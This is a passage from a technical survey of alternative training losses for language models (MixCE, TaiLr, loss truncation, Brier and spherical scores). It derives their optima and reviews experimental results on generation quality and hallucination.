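MixCE first replaces log p(x) with p(x) in the reverse cross-entropy, so that the aim becomes to maximise Σ q(x) p(x), the average human probability of the model's texts. Both versions favour texts that people are more likely to write, but they differ greatly on texts that people never write. The faulty model that puts 0.10 of its probability on an impossible token has an infinite reverse cross-entropy, but under the replacement its score falls only from 0.46 to 0.41. The replacement therefore removes most of the heavy penalty for unreal text, which was the reason for adding the reverse term.

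Next comes the identity behind policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning. Since ∇q = q ∇log q,

∇ Σ q(x) p(x) = Σ q(x) p(x) ∇log q(x).

The right-hand side, read as an average over the model's own texts, is a policy gradient with the reward p(x), which nobody can compute. But the product q(x) p(x) is symmetric, so the same sum is also an average over human texts, each weighted by q(x). This third step is also exact. Training can then sample texts from the corpus and compute their weights with the model, without generating any text or computing p(x). The step depends on having replaced log p(x) with p(x) earlier, because a sum with log p(x) would have no factor p(x) to average over.

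Because of the exchange, training never uses the model's bad outputs. It can lower their probability only by raising the probability of real text, since the probabilities must sum to 1. It also doesn't reward a good paraphrase that is missing from the corpus, which usually contains each long text only once.

The fourth step is the largest departure. The weight q(x) is a product over all the tokens in the text, and for anything longer than a sentence it is practically zero. Next to η it would vanish, and the mixture would reduce to MLE with a smaller learning rate. Zhang and colleagues replace the product with the probability of each single token, so that every token has its own weight. Adding the forward term gives the gradient used in training, which for each observed token is

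−[η + (1 − η) q] ∇log q,

with q now the model's probability for that token after the real prefix, treated as a fixed number.

A token's own probability is not a good estimate of the probability of the text around it, so this step changes the objective. In the earlier example of texts that begin with A or B, training with the whole-text weight and η = 0 would lead to the most common text, which begins with B. Training with token weights leads to A, the most common first token.

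*On the Generalization of SFT* compares whole-text weights with token weights for fine-tuning with the reverse term alone. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 15.9% on five benchmarks before fine-tuning. Weighting each response by its full probability gave 15.8%, using the geometric mean of its token probabilities gave 17.2%, and using token weights gave 31.6%. So whole-text weights barely help in practice, and the success of token weights is weak evidence about the objective they were meant to approximate.

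Zhang and colleagues revised their paper in May 2024, and its appendix derives the same weight without the last step. It applies the reverse cross-entropy to one next-token distribution at a time. The model proposes a next token after a prefix from real text, and the proposal is scored by its human probability. Replacing log p with p turns the reverse term into Σ p q, which is the expected accuracy at that position, and the same exchange of averages gives the weight q. This justification is cleaner because it doesn't require dropping a product. But all the prefixes now come from human text, so the token-level version doesn't score what the model writes after its own mistakes, whereas the ideal objective scored whole passages written by the model.

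Adding the dropped entropy back at this point would not recover p. Minimising −Σ p q − H(q) for each next token gives q proportional to exp(p), whereas the same objective with log p in place of p gives q = p. In the example, q would be (0.43, 0.32, 0.26). Over a real vocabulary, q would be nearly uniform, because every impossible token would get the weight exp(0) = 1 before normalisation.

### What the usable loss teaches

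Putting the token weight into the optimum condition gives

qᵢ = η pᵢ / (W − (1 − η) pᵢ),

where W is the average token weight, which is fixed by the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. With η = 0.5, the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes about (0.68, 0.25, 0.07). The usable loss is a sharpener, then, and the mixture of the two KLs from which the idea descends is not.

| η | Usable MixCE | Ideal mixture of cross-entropies | Mixture of KLs |
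|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.61, 0.29, 0.10) | (0.62, 0.29, 0.09) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| 0.7 | (0.63, 0.28, 0.09) | (0.68, 0.26, 0.06) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| 0.5 | (0.68, 0.25, 0.07) | (0.76, 0.20, 0.04) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| 0.3 | (0.75, 0.20, 0.05) | (0.85, 0.13, 0.02) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| 0.1 | (0.89, 0.09, 0.02) | (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |

İrsoy's leaky loss, with its weight of q + 0.1, is MixCE at η = 1/11. At η = 0 the weight is q alone, the same as in the total-variation loss TaiLr with γ = 1 and in GOLD with a reward of 1 and no floor.

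MixCE sharpens the distribution mainly among its most likely tokens. At η = 0.5, the ratio between the first and second tokens changes as it would at a temperature of 0.70, but the ratio between the second and third changes only as it would at 0.88. Because the weight never falls below η, very rare tokens all have a weight of about η. The loss therefore scales them all down by about the same factor, η/W, and their proportions to one another barely change. A temperature below 1, by contrast, cuts a token harder the rarer it is.

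Suppose that after some prefix the model learns to put 10% of its probability on thousands of nonsense tokens, each with a tiny share. MixCE was meant to suppress such tokens, and it reduces their total to about 7% at η = 0.5 and about 2% at η = 0.1. At η = 0.1, though, the probability of the top token has grown from 0.54 to 0.87. A temperature of 0.5 removes practically all of the nonsense and raises the top token to only 0.78.

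The strength of the effect also varies by position. W equals η + (1 − η) times the model's expected accuracy, so when the next token is hard to predict, W is close to η and the factor η/W is close to 1. With η = 0.5 and an expected accuracy of 5%, MixCE removes only about 5% of the junk. It sharpens most where the next token is already fairly predictable. Top-p instead cuts roughly the same share of the tail after every prefix, however open-ended.

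MixCE preserves the ranking of tokens by probability, since qᵢ increases with pᵢ. The most likely next token is therefore the same under MLE and MixCE, and greedy decoding from the two optima gives identical text. As expected, Zhang and colleagues found that greedy decoding from models trained with MixCE still produces loops.

### Experiments with a known distribution

To test the objective apart from its approximations, Zhang and colleagues built synthetic languages in which they knew p. Each was a bigram model, where the next token depends only on the current one, so a table of transition probabilities fully described it. The vocabularies had 20, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 tokens. Because they knew p, they could compute the reverse cross-entropy exactly. They compared six objectives: forward KL (that is, MLE), reverse KL, a mixture of the two KLs, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric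 measure that compares both distributions with their average), exact MixCE and approximate MixCE.

The evaluation measured how far the learned transition table was from the true one and how much probability the model gave to transitions that never occur in the language. Exact MixCE clearly improved on MLE, while the approximate version improved on MLE by much less.

Both the exact and approximate losses can do better than MLE even though their optima differ from p, probably because of the impossible transitions. A network trained with MLE on a finite sample leaves some probability on these transitions, and the exact reverse term penalizes that probability without limit. A high η can keep this benefit while distorting the possible transitions only slightly, as the top row of the table suggests. The approximate loss has no comparable penalty. It can only move probability towards common tokens,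 which helps when the errors happen to be on rare ones.

These results support the original diagnosis that MLE leaves too much probability on unreal text and that a term averaging over the model's text can remove the excess. They give much weaker support for the loss developers could use in practice, because most of the gain depended on knowing p.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2

Only the approximate version can be used with real text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on three datasets: WikiText (Wikipedia articles), WebText (web pages like those GPT-2 was pretrained on) and WritingPrompts (stories from a Reddit forum). They generated continuations by unbiased sampling and compared them with human text on perplexity, diversity, MAUVE and coherence (how closely a continuation's vector matches its prompt's).

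MixCE usually worsened perplexity on held-out text, as expected, because a sharper distribution assigns very low probability to unusual wording in real text. The other three measures improved. MAUVE and coherence rose, and the diversity score moved closer to the human value, mostly by falling, because MLE samples contained more distinct phrases than human text does.

"Better diversity" here means diversity closer to that of human text, not more variety. Nonsense raises the count of distinct phrases, so a sharper model can lower the count and bring it closer to the human level. The count also doesn't measure how much a model's continuations of the same prompt differ, and sharpening would probably reduce that variation.

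Human judges then compared pairs of continuations, one from each model, and could also call a pair equal:

| Dataset | Judgements for MixCE | Judgements for MLE |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 135 | 85 |
| WebText | 139 | 79 |
| WritingPrompts | 111 | 119 |

Excluding ties, MixCE won 61% of the judgements on WikiText and 64% on WebText. If the judgements were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. On WritingPrompts, the difference could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that stories are less predictable than encyclopaedia articles, and MixCE changes little where the next token is hard to predict. Readers may also be more forgiving of strange turns in stories. These data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

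All of these comparisons use unbiased sampling, where MLE is weakest. Zhang and colleagues also applied top-p sampling to both kinds of model. Once they had tuned p, the models trained with MLE were about as good as those trained with MixCE. This comparison matters more for choosing a loss. The result fits the analysis of the optimum, because a sharper training target and a truncated decoding rule remove much the same text, so either one gives most of the benefit. On these datasets, MixCE did not meet Nguyen's standard that a new loss should beat MLE with good decoding.

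A remaining argument for MixCE is that a model needs no decoding settings if it produces good text under unbiased sampling. A user can also score any text with the same probabilities the model samples from, which truncation prevents. But changing η requires another training run, while a decoding setting can be changed in seconds.

### Choosing η

Zhang and colleagues chose values of η for GPT-2 that ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the dataset and the size of the model. Across that range, the top token's probability in the worked example falls from 0.89 to 0.63. Developers therefore have to search for a suitable η, and they have to compare values using a measure of generated text, because held-out perplexity would nearly always favour η = 1.

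Searching a narrow range of mixing coefficients can miss MixCE's effect. Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *EMO*, reran MixCE on GPT-2 with coefficients of only 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the MAUVE gains over MLE were small. A small effect is about what one would predict at 0.9, where the optimum is barely distinguishable from p.

Moderate values of η have a mild effect because the weight always lies between η and 1. At η = 0.5, no token can count more than twice as much as another. At η = 0.1 the limit is ten times, and at η = 0 there is no limit.

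### The collapse at η = 0

*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without the forward term, repeated rounds of training in the limit put all probability on the most common token in the data, provided there is a single most common token and the starting model gives it nonzero probability. The proof assumes that in each round the weights stay fixed at the model's current probabilities and the model is trained until it fits the weighted data perfectly. Each round then multiplies the model's distribution by the data distribution p and renormalises. For example, a model that starts at p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) reaches (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) after one round and (0.97, 0.03, 0.0001) after four.

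Real training takes small steps and never completes a round, but it moves in the same direction. When Hu and colleagues tracked a model during fine-tuning with the weight q, nearly all the probability soon went to the top-ranked token, while under MLE the distribution stayed comparatively broad. The sharpening reinforces itself because the weights come from the model being trained, so a token that gains probability also gains weight. According to *PriFT* (2026), fine-tuning methods use such weights to emphasise tokens that fit the model's own distribution and to reduce potentially harmful updates.

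A positive η breaks the loop because rare tokens in the data keep a weight of at least η, however low a probability the model assigns them. In the same idealised rounds, the distribution then settles at the optimum in the table above instead of sharpening indefinitely.

Several fine-tuning methods since 2023 have nevertheless started from the weight q alone, in settings where a single good answer is enough. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 31.6% with this weight and 18.0% with MLE. But all of those scores come from sampling at a temperature of 1, which favours the sharper model, so some of the gap might close if the MLE model were sampled at a lower temperature.

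The same weight hurt accuracy on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, accuracy was 31.2% before fine-tuning, 36.6% after MLE and 30.1% after training with the weight q. Unknown facts, like the unfamiliar puzzles that Li and colleagues tried, consist of tokens with low probability under the model, so they get almost no weight. MixCE at η = 0.1 gives a token with probability 0.001 about a hundred times more weight than q does. It should therefore learn new facts much better than training with q alone, though more slowly, relative to familiar tokens, than MLE does.

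### Uses since 2023

Later work mostly cites MixCE or uses it as a baseline. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it among earlier attempts to stabilise fine-tuning, but compares its own method with MLE and with the weight q, not with MixCE. *On the Generalization of SFT* also cites it as related work. The recent results on mathematics and code are therefore evidence about only one end of the MixCE family, and they do not show whether an intermediate η would have kept the gains and avoided the loss on facts.

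*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also combines a q-weighted loss with a term that restrains the model. It adds a penalty of λ times KL(b‖q), where b is the model before fine-tuning, to keep the model from drifting. The forward cross-entropy in MixCE serves the same purpose, but it ties the model to the data instead of to its starting point.

The two are closer than they look. Setting the average gradient of the anchored loss to zero gives

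qᵢ = λ bᵢ / (C − pᵢ),

where C is again the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the starting model already matched the data, so that b = p, this would be the MixCE optimum with λ = η/(1 − η). A penalty of λ = 0.1 corresponds to η = 1/11 and turns the example into (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). When the fine-tuning data differ from what the model learned before, the methods part ways: the anchor protects the model's old habits, including its mistakes, while MixCE's forward term keeps pulling it towards the new text.

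The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the anchored version, with a penalty of 0.1, to fine-tune the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2 on example runs of an agent that uses software tools. The developers estimate the penalty only on the tokens that occur in the training examples, which reduces computation but means the method no longer corresponds exactly to MixCE. They use the q weight to concentrate on tokens the model is already confident about and to reduce the effect of noise. They do not aim for varied output, which is unnecessary for an agent that has to call the right tool.

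## Total variation distance: TaiLr and loss truncation

Both KL divergences behind MixCE can become infinite. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, and it penalises a model equally for missing real text and for producing unreal text. Ji and colleagues designed TaiLr, a token-level loss, to minimise this distance. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, tried to reduce it by discarding the training examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability. In practice, both methods train the model towards a version of p without its rarest parts, rather than minimising total variation distance.

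### A judge's chance of telling two sources apart

The total variation distance between p and q has two equivalent forms:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p − q| = 1 − Σ min(p, q).

The second form subtracts the overlap of the two distributions from 1. The distance is 0.10 for both faulty models compared earlier, the one that puts 0.10 of its probability on an impossible token and the one that omits the third real token.

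The distance also measures how well the best possible judge can tell real texts from the model's. The judge sees one text, which is equally likely to be real or from the model. This judge knows both distributions, answers "real" whenever p(x) is larger than q(x), and is right with probability ½ + ½ TV, which is 55% for either faulty model. Kang and Hashimoto write the same relation as TV = 1 − 2 × (the best judge's error rate) and call the distance distinguishability.

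MLE already limits this distance to some extent, because TV² is at most half the forward KL (Pinsker's inequality). For the model with the impossible token, forward KL is 0.105, so TV is at most 0.23, and its true value is 0.10. For the model that lacks a real token, forward KL is infinite and the inequality gives no bound. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the inequality to show that a model which approximately minimises the next-token loss produces text that no recurrent network of bounded size can tell from the training data over a window of k tokens. This is a weaker guarantee than a small TV, because the judge in the definition of TV has no limit on its size or window.

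Total variation distance is also robust to outliers. If any junk replaces a share ε of the data, the distance between the data and any model changes by at most ε. Forward KL can change by any amount, because a single junk text with a model probability near zero adds a very large loss. Kang and Hashimoto fitted one bell curve to a main cluster of data and a smaller, invalid one. The curve with the lowest log loss again peaked between the clusters, so decoding rules that favour likely outputs could not have fixed the problem. The curve with the lowest total variation distance stayed on the main cluster.

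This robustness depends on the model being too limited to match the data distribution exactly. TV is zero only when q = p, so a model that can represent any distribution and minimises the true distance will generate the junk in its data exactly as often as it occurs there, as it would under MLE.

### How the gradient differs from MLE

For a text x sampled from the data, the forward-KL gradient is −∇q(x)/q(x). Ji and colleagues derive the corresponding gradient for total variation distance:

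- −∇q(x)/p(x) if q(x) is below p(x);
- zero if q(x) is at or above p(x).

If a text has a true probability of 0.001 and a model probability of 0.00001, MLE multiplies ∇q by 100,000 and total variation distance multiplies it by 1,000. If the model already gives the text too much probability, MLE still pushes that probability up, while the total variation gradient is zero.

Averaging over the data weights each text by p(x), which cancels the 1/p(x). Every underestimated text therefore contributes −∇q(x), however badly the model underestimates it, whereas under MLE it contributes −(p/q)∇q. For these texts, the total variation gradient is the log-likelihood gradient weighted by q/p. Like the other weights that rise with q, this one reduces the influence of junk but also slows learning from good text to which the model still gives low probability.

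### Building TaiLr

Two obstacles prevent direct training on this distance. It compares probabilities of whole texts, and it requires p, which nobody knows for human writing.

Whole-text distances are also too strict to be informative. The earlier model, which puts 1% of its probability on impossible tokens at each step, has a distance of 0.87 from real text over 200 tokens. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) reports high whole-sequence distances even between two transformers trained on the same simple random process from different random seeds. It therefore also measures the distance token by token.

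Ji and colleagues make the same move with a bound:

TV(p, q) ≤ the average over real texts of Σₜ TV(pₜ, qₜ),

where pₜ and qₜ are the next-token distributions at position t after the real prefix. The proof starts from a text whose token probabilities all come from q and changes them to p one position at a time. The total difference cannot exceed the sum of the single changes. For the model with 1% of junk per step, the bound gives 0.10 for 10 tokens, where the true distance is 0.096. For 200 tokens it gives 2, which is useless as a guarantee because the distance cannot exceed 1. The bound still reaches zero at q = p, though, so minimising it exactly would teach the right distribution.

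The next step replaces the unknown pₜ with a one-hot distribution, which gives probability 1 to the observed token w and 0 to every other. Averaged over the tokens that occur in real text, these one-hot distributions equal pₜ. Because the absolute value is a convex function, the average distance from the one-hot distributions to q is at least the distance from pₜ to q, which gives another upper bound. The distance from q to a one-hot distribution is simply 1 − q(w), so the bound is

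1 − Σ p q.

This is 1 minus the expected accuracy. It is linear in q, so its minimum puts all the probability on the most likely token. In the three-token example, the bound is 0.54 for the correct model, although the true distance is 0. For the model that always picks the top token, the bound and the true distance are both 0.4. Ji and colleagues state that minimising the average distance to the one-hot distributions also minimises the distance to p, but minimising an upper bound does not guarantee this when the bound is looser for some models than for others.

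The same substitution is harmless in MLE because cross-entropy and forward KL differ only by the entropy of p, which doesn't depend on the model, whereas for total variation distance the gap does. This problem doesn't arise when p is known, as in speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes tokens that a larger model accepts or rejects. The target is the larger model's full next-token distribution. *TVP* (2026) trains draft models on the exact token-level distance and compares it with cross-entropy, forward KL and fixed mixtures of them.

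For human text, Ji and colleagues soften the one-hot distribution by mixing in the model's own prediction:

p̂ = γ · (one-hot on w) + (1 − γ) · q.

They bound the error of this proxy by a bias and a variance. The bias is (1 − γ) TV(p, q), which shrinks as the model improves. The variance is γ(1 − Σ p²), or 0.54γ in the example. It grows with the unpredictability of the next token, so a small γ is supposed to suit open-ended text. This "variance" is the fixed gap between the bound and the true distance, rather than sampling noise that more data would average out. At γ = 1 it is the 0.54 calculated above.

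The parameter γ enters the final loss in an unexpected way. The distance between the proxy and the model is an average over tokens drawn from the proxy, and training treats the proxy as fixed. If the drawn token is not w, the model already gives it more probability than the proxy does, so the gradient is zero. If the drawn token is w, the gradient is −∇q(w)/p̂(w). A faithful estimate would draw w only a share p̂(w) of the time. The two factors would cancel and leave −∇q(w), the gradient of expected accuracy, whatever the value of γ. Ji and colleagues consider the zero gradients inefficient and always use w, but they do not multiply by p̂(w) to compensate. The denominator therefore remains, and each observed token gets the weight

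q / (γ + (1 − γ)q).

At γ = 1, the weight is q. As γ approaches 0, the weight approaches 1, which gives MLE. In between, γ acts as a soft threshold. A token whose probability is about γ gets about half weight, a much likelier token gets nearly full weight, and a much less likely token gets almost none. At γ = 0.1, the weights for probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.001 are 0.94, 0.53 and 0.01. The step that departs from total variation distance also keeps the loss from collapsing onto the top token.

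### What TaiLr teaches

Verine and colleagues show that the weighted loss has the same gradient as −log(γ + (1 − γ)q), up to a constant factor. TaiLr is thus ordinary log loss on a probability that can never fall below γ. A model can give an observed token a probability of zero and pay only −log γ, which is 2.3 for γ = 0.1 and 11.5 for γ = 0.00001. From this form they derive the population optimum for a vocabulary of V tokens:

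qᵢ = [pᵢ(1 − γ + Vγ) − γ] / (1 − γ).

With a vocabulary of V = 3 tokens and γ = 0.1, TaiLr changes the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.69, 0.29, 0.02). According to Verine and colleagues, tokens with a true probability above 1/V gain probability and the others lose it, so TaiLr probably raises precision.

The formula can produce negative numbers because the derivation doesn't require probabilities to be nonnegative. If a fourth token that never occurs were added, the formula would give it −0.11 and raise the top token to 0.76. At the actual optimum, such tokens have probability zero. The formula then applies to the remaining tokens, with p renormalised over them and V equal to their number, which restores (0.69, 0.29, 0.02). Most tokens in a real vocabulary are impossible after most prefixes, so this correction always matters.

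TaiLr also removes rare tokens that do occur. If the third token had a probability of 0.08 and the others 0.62 and 0.30, the optimum would be (0.71, 0.29, 0). This resembles truncated sampling, but TaiLr also sharpens the distribution over the tokens it keeps, and its cut-off depends on the prefix. After a prefix with 1,000 equally likely continuations, it removes none of them, even at γ = 0.1. It puts all the probability on the top token when the second most likely token is at most γ times as likely.

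In the earlier example, MixCE at η = 0.5 left about 7% of the probability on thousands of nonsense tokens. TaiLr at γ = 0.1 removes all of it, but also lowers the probability of the third real token from 0.09 to 0.02.

The experiments used a modified version. Because early predictions are nearly random, Ji and colleagues set a minimum for the weight, which they tuned along with γ. With a minimum above zero, no token that occurs in the data can vanish entirely. For the settings they chose, the optimum for the shared example is:

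| Task | γ | Minimum weight | Optimum without minimum | Optimum with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.00001 | 0.2 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| Translation | 0.1 | 0.3 | (0.69, 0.29, 0.02) | (0.68, 0.28, 0.04) |
| Summarisation | 0.8 | 0.2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.87, 0.10, 0.03) |

Only the summarisation setting strongly sharpens common tokens. In the story setting, TaiLr behaves like MLE except on tokens with probabilities near or below 1 in 100,000, whose weight drops to as little as a fifth. The combined effect can still matter. If 10% of the probability were spread over 50,000 such tokens, the optimum would put only about 2% on them.

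### TaiLr in experiments

Ji and colleagues first tested TaiLr where they knew p. They trained a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on image captions and treated it as the source of real text. They then trained two more LSTMs of the same design on 10,000 of its samples, one with MLE and one with TaiLr. Oracle perplexity measures how improbable a model's samples are under the source, so lower values indicate more plausible text.

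| Measure | MLE | TaiLr | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle perplexity | 31.64 | 26.91 | – |
| Perplexity on held-out text | 22.64 | 22.42 | – |
| BLEU-4 | 27.74 | 28.36 | 35.40 |
| Self-BLEU-4 | 33.27 | 28.91 | 30.83 |

TaiLr improved plausibility without reducing coverage. The best γ was 0.0000001, at which the population optimum is practically p, so the gain must come from how the two losses treat a small sample, not from a sharper target. This is probably because TaiLr is less sensitive to tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability. A test with a stronger source, GPT-2 Medium, and 400,000 training sequences gave only weak support. Oracle perplexity fell from 138.35 to 137.59, or about 0.5%, and held-out perplexity fell from 260.09 to 253.01.

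Ji and colleagues also tested for data void overestimation, the excess probability on corrupted text that they blame for degeneration. They took 20,000 samples from the LSTM source and corrupted each one in 30 small steps, by repeating a token, deleting the last one or substituting a random one. For every version they compared the model's log-probability with the true one. The largest overestimate per text grew with text length under MLE but stayed nearly constant under TaiLr. TaiLr's advantage was in these worst overestimates. It did not make corrupted text less probable across the board, since the corrupted samples had an average negative log-likelihood of 11.09 under MLE and 10.82 under TaiLr.

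They also measured exposure bias, the buildup of errors when a model continues its own text. For prefixes of up to 15 tokens, the model's error on self-generated prefixes exceeded its error on prefixes from the source by 40.1% for MLE and 8.6% for TaiLr. This is the largest difference in any test with a known source, but it comes from the small caption model.

On real data, Ji and colleagues compared TaiLr with MLE, GOLD, loss truncation and two other losses. For German–English translation, a transformer trained from scratch scored 35.05 BLEU with TaiLr, 34.68 with GOLD, 34.48 with loss truncation and 34.27 with MLE. On a much stronger system that uses pretrained word representations, TaiLr raised BLEU from 38.01 to 39.12. The gain was 0.50 when that system learned both translation directions. When they fine-tuned BART to write news headlines, TaiLr raised ROUGE-L, which measures overlap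 with the reference summary, from 35.70 to 36.24. These gains are consistent but small, and they were measured with beam search, so they do not show whether sampled text improved.

Story writing is the more relevant test. BART models fine-tuned on WritingPrompts wrote stories for 1,000 titles with top-p sampling at 0.95:

| Loss | MAUVE (× 100) | Distinct 4-grams (%) | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
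| MLE | 56.42 | 84.28 | 10.31 |
| TaiLr | 64.64 | 85.56 | 9.73 |
| Loss truncation | 45.35 | 76.51 | 13.41 |
| GOLD | 15.44 | 46.98 | 28.23 |

TaiLr beat MLE on all three measures without making the outputs less varied. GOLD, which uses the same weight as TaiLr at γ = 1 except for the minimum, did very badly, which illustrates how much the denominator matters. All the models used the same top-p value, so the comparison does not show whether MLE with tuned decoding would have matched TaiLr. Verine and colleagues later found no such MAUVE gain with the same γ and a different model, and extended TaiLr into a loss called λ-PR that can favour coverage.

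Choosing γ matters more than choosing η in MixCE, because useful values of γ span several orders of magnitude. On stories, MAUVE peaked near γ = 0.00001 and fell quickly as γ approached 1. On translation, BLEU peaked near 0.1 and fell on either side. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy and argue that γ should be smaller for less predictable text. This may be because a token with a probability of 0.01 is often a mistake in translation but a good word in a story. Ji and colleagues recommend using the model's average loss on the training data as a guide and choosing γ so that most weights stay fairly large.

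### Loss truncation

Loss truncation applies a similar idea to whole examples. It either trains on an example with the ordinary log loss or ignores it.

Kang and Hashimoto developed loss truncation after studying the Gigaword dataset, which is used to train models to write a headline from the opening of a news article. They classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article. For example, one headline about a Microsoft software release added the word "Thursday". A model that learns to predict such words must invent them for other articles. Headlines with new facts had an average log loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained new facts, which suggested that high loss could be used to identify bad data.

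The theoretical argument extends Pinsker's inequality. Let r be the data distribution after removal of a share c of the data, renormalised. Then

TV(p, q)² ≤ ½ KL(r‖q) + 2c + c².

If a model fits 90% of the data perfectly and gives the other 10% zero probability, forward KL is infinite, but with c = 0.1 this bound limits the total variation distance to 0.46. The true distance is 0.10. Removing a share c of the data moves the distribution by at most c in total variation, so a tighter bound is c + √(½ KL(r‖q)), which gives exactly 0.10 here. The looser bound is also uninformative once c exceeds 0.41, because its right-hand side is then above 1, and the main experiments used c = 0.6.

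The bound holds for any removed share, and the best choice would be the one that makes it smallest. Since searching all possible subsets is infeasible, Kang and Hashimoto remove the examples with the highest loss. Training has three parts:

1. **Hot start.** The model trains on all the data with MLE, because losses at the start reveal nothing about quality. Bad examples can also still teach fluent grammar.
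2. **Quantile estimate.** The algorithm keeps a histogram of the last 10,000 example losses and finds the value that separates the highest share c from the rest.
3. **Dropping.** In each batch, the algorithm sets the loss of every example above that value to zero.

If the three tokens in the shared example were complete texts, loss truncation with c = 0.1 would drop the rarest and train the model towards (0.667, 0.333, 0), the same distribution that top-p sampling gives at 0.9. Verine and colleagues prove more generally that loss truncation optimises precision while fixing recall at 1 − c. It discards a share c of the data whether or not that much is noise. On Gigaword, c = 0.6 is far above the 35% of headlines with new facts, so at least two in five of the dropped headlines must have been valid.

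### Human evaluation of loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto trained an LSTM with attention on Gigaword and evaluated it with HUSE, which estimates 1 − TV. They also computed separate scores for quality and diversity:

| Training and decoding | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss truncation, unbiased sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| MLE, unbiased sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| MLE, top-p 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
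| MLE, top-k 100 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| MLE, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

Compared with MLE under unbiased sampling, loss truncation gained 0.12 in quality and lost 0.10 in diversity. The estimated total variation distance fell only from 0.45 to 0.42. Top-k and top-p sampling scored much lower on HUSE, as truncated methods usually do.

Users who want only reliable outputs can combine the method with rejection sampling. The model generates N headlines for an article, keeps the αN with the lowest loss and picks one at random. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information came from the article. The average was 3.79 for this combination with α = 0.1, 3.63 for the human headlines, 3.51 for MLE with beam search and 2.96 for MLE with unbiased sampling. Many human headlines contain facts from outside the article, which helps explain why the combination scored higher. The survey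 did not include an MLE model with the same rejection rule, so it does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the decoding method.

### High loss is an unreliable sign of bad data

Loss truncation did worse than MLE on stories in the test by Ji and colleagues, partly because it drops longer texts first. An example's loss is the sum of its token losses, so longer texts have higher losses. The resulting stories averaged 384 tokens, against 511 for MLE. Ji and colleagues add that it is hard to determine how long the hot start should last, since the losses are uninformative if the model is still too random or already too certain.

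An unpredictable context can also cause a high loss, as *Guarding Text Generation Models against Data Noise with Error Norm Truncation* (2023) points out. A good continuation of an open-ended prompt may have a low probability because many others are equally good. The single cut-off for the whole dataset then removes open-ended examples before predictable ones, even if the predictable ones contain errors.

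Flores and Cohan (2024) tested the assumption most thoroughly, in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*. They fine-tuned BART on five summarisation and simplification datasets and counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a name, number, date or medical condition missing from the source text. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated outputs. The third method computes the cut-off from the losses on these kinds of items alone. The last deletes every reference sentence that contains an item missing from the source, then trains with MLE.

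| Dataset | MLE | Loss truncation | Cut-off from names and numbers | Sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 |
| XSum (news) | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 |

Loss truncation reduced hallucination on all five datasets, but by less than ten percentage points on three of them. The reductions were limited because loss did not cleanly separate references with unsupported facts from those without. Before fine-tuning, the two groups had practically the same average loss. After one epoch, the references with unsupported facts had higher losses on every dataset, but the groups overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them cleanly. On XSum, for instance, the averages were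 0.049 and 0.043. Most words in a sentence are not names or numbers, and their losses obscure differences in the losses of the few that are.

Using only those few words gave a clearer signal on Cochrane and ASSET, but on Cochrane the outputs overlapped much less with the reference summaries. ROUGE-L there fell from 44.7 with MLE to 37.6 with ordinary loss truncation and 21.8 with the refined version. On CNN/DailyMail, deleting the unsupported sentences roughly halved hallucination and raised ROUGE-L from 29.9 to 34.5. When a simple program can recognise the faulty data, cleaning it and keeping MLE can therefore work better than a loss that relies on an estimate of which examples are bad.

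## Brier and spherical scores as training losses

MixCE, TaiLr and GOLD depend only on the probability of the observed token, so they cannot have the data distribution p as their optimum. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the model spreads probability over the other tokens, and their only optimum is p. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao and colleagues trained language models with both scores, to their knowledge for the first time. MLE has the same optimum, so any difference in practice comes from limited data, limited capacity or training that stops early.

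### Four scores and their optima

A score grades a forecast, with higher values for better ones, and the training loss is its negative. If the model predicts the distribution q and token i occurs, the Brier score is

2qᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼ².

This equals 1 minus the squared distance between q and a distribution that puts all its probability on token i. The spherical score is

qᵢ / |q|, where |q| = √(Σⱼ qⱼ²).

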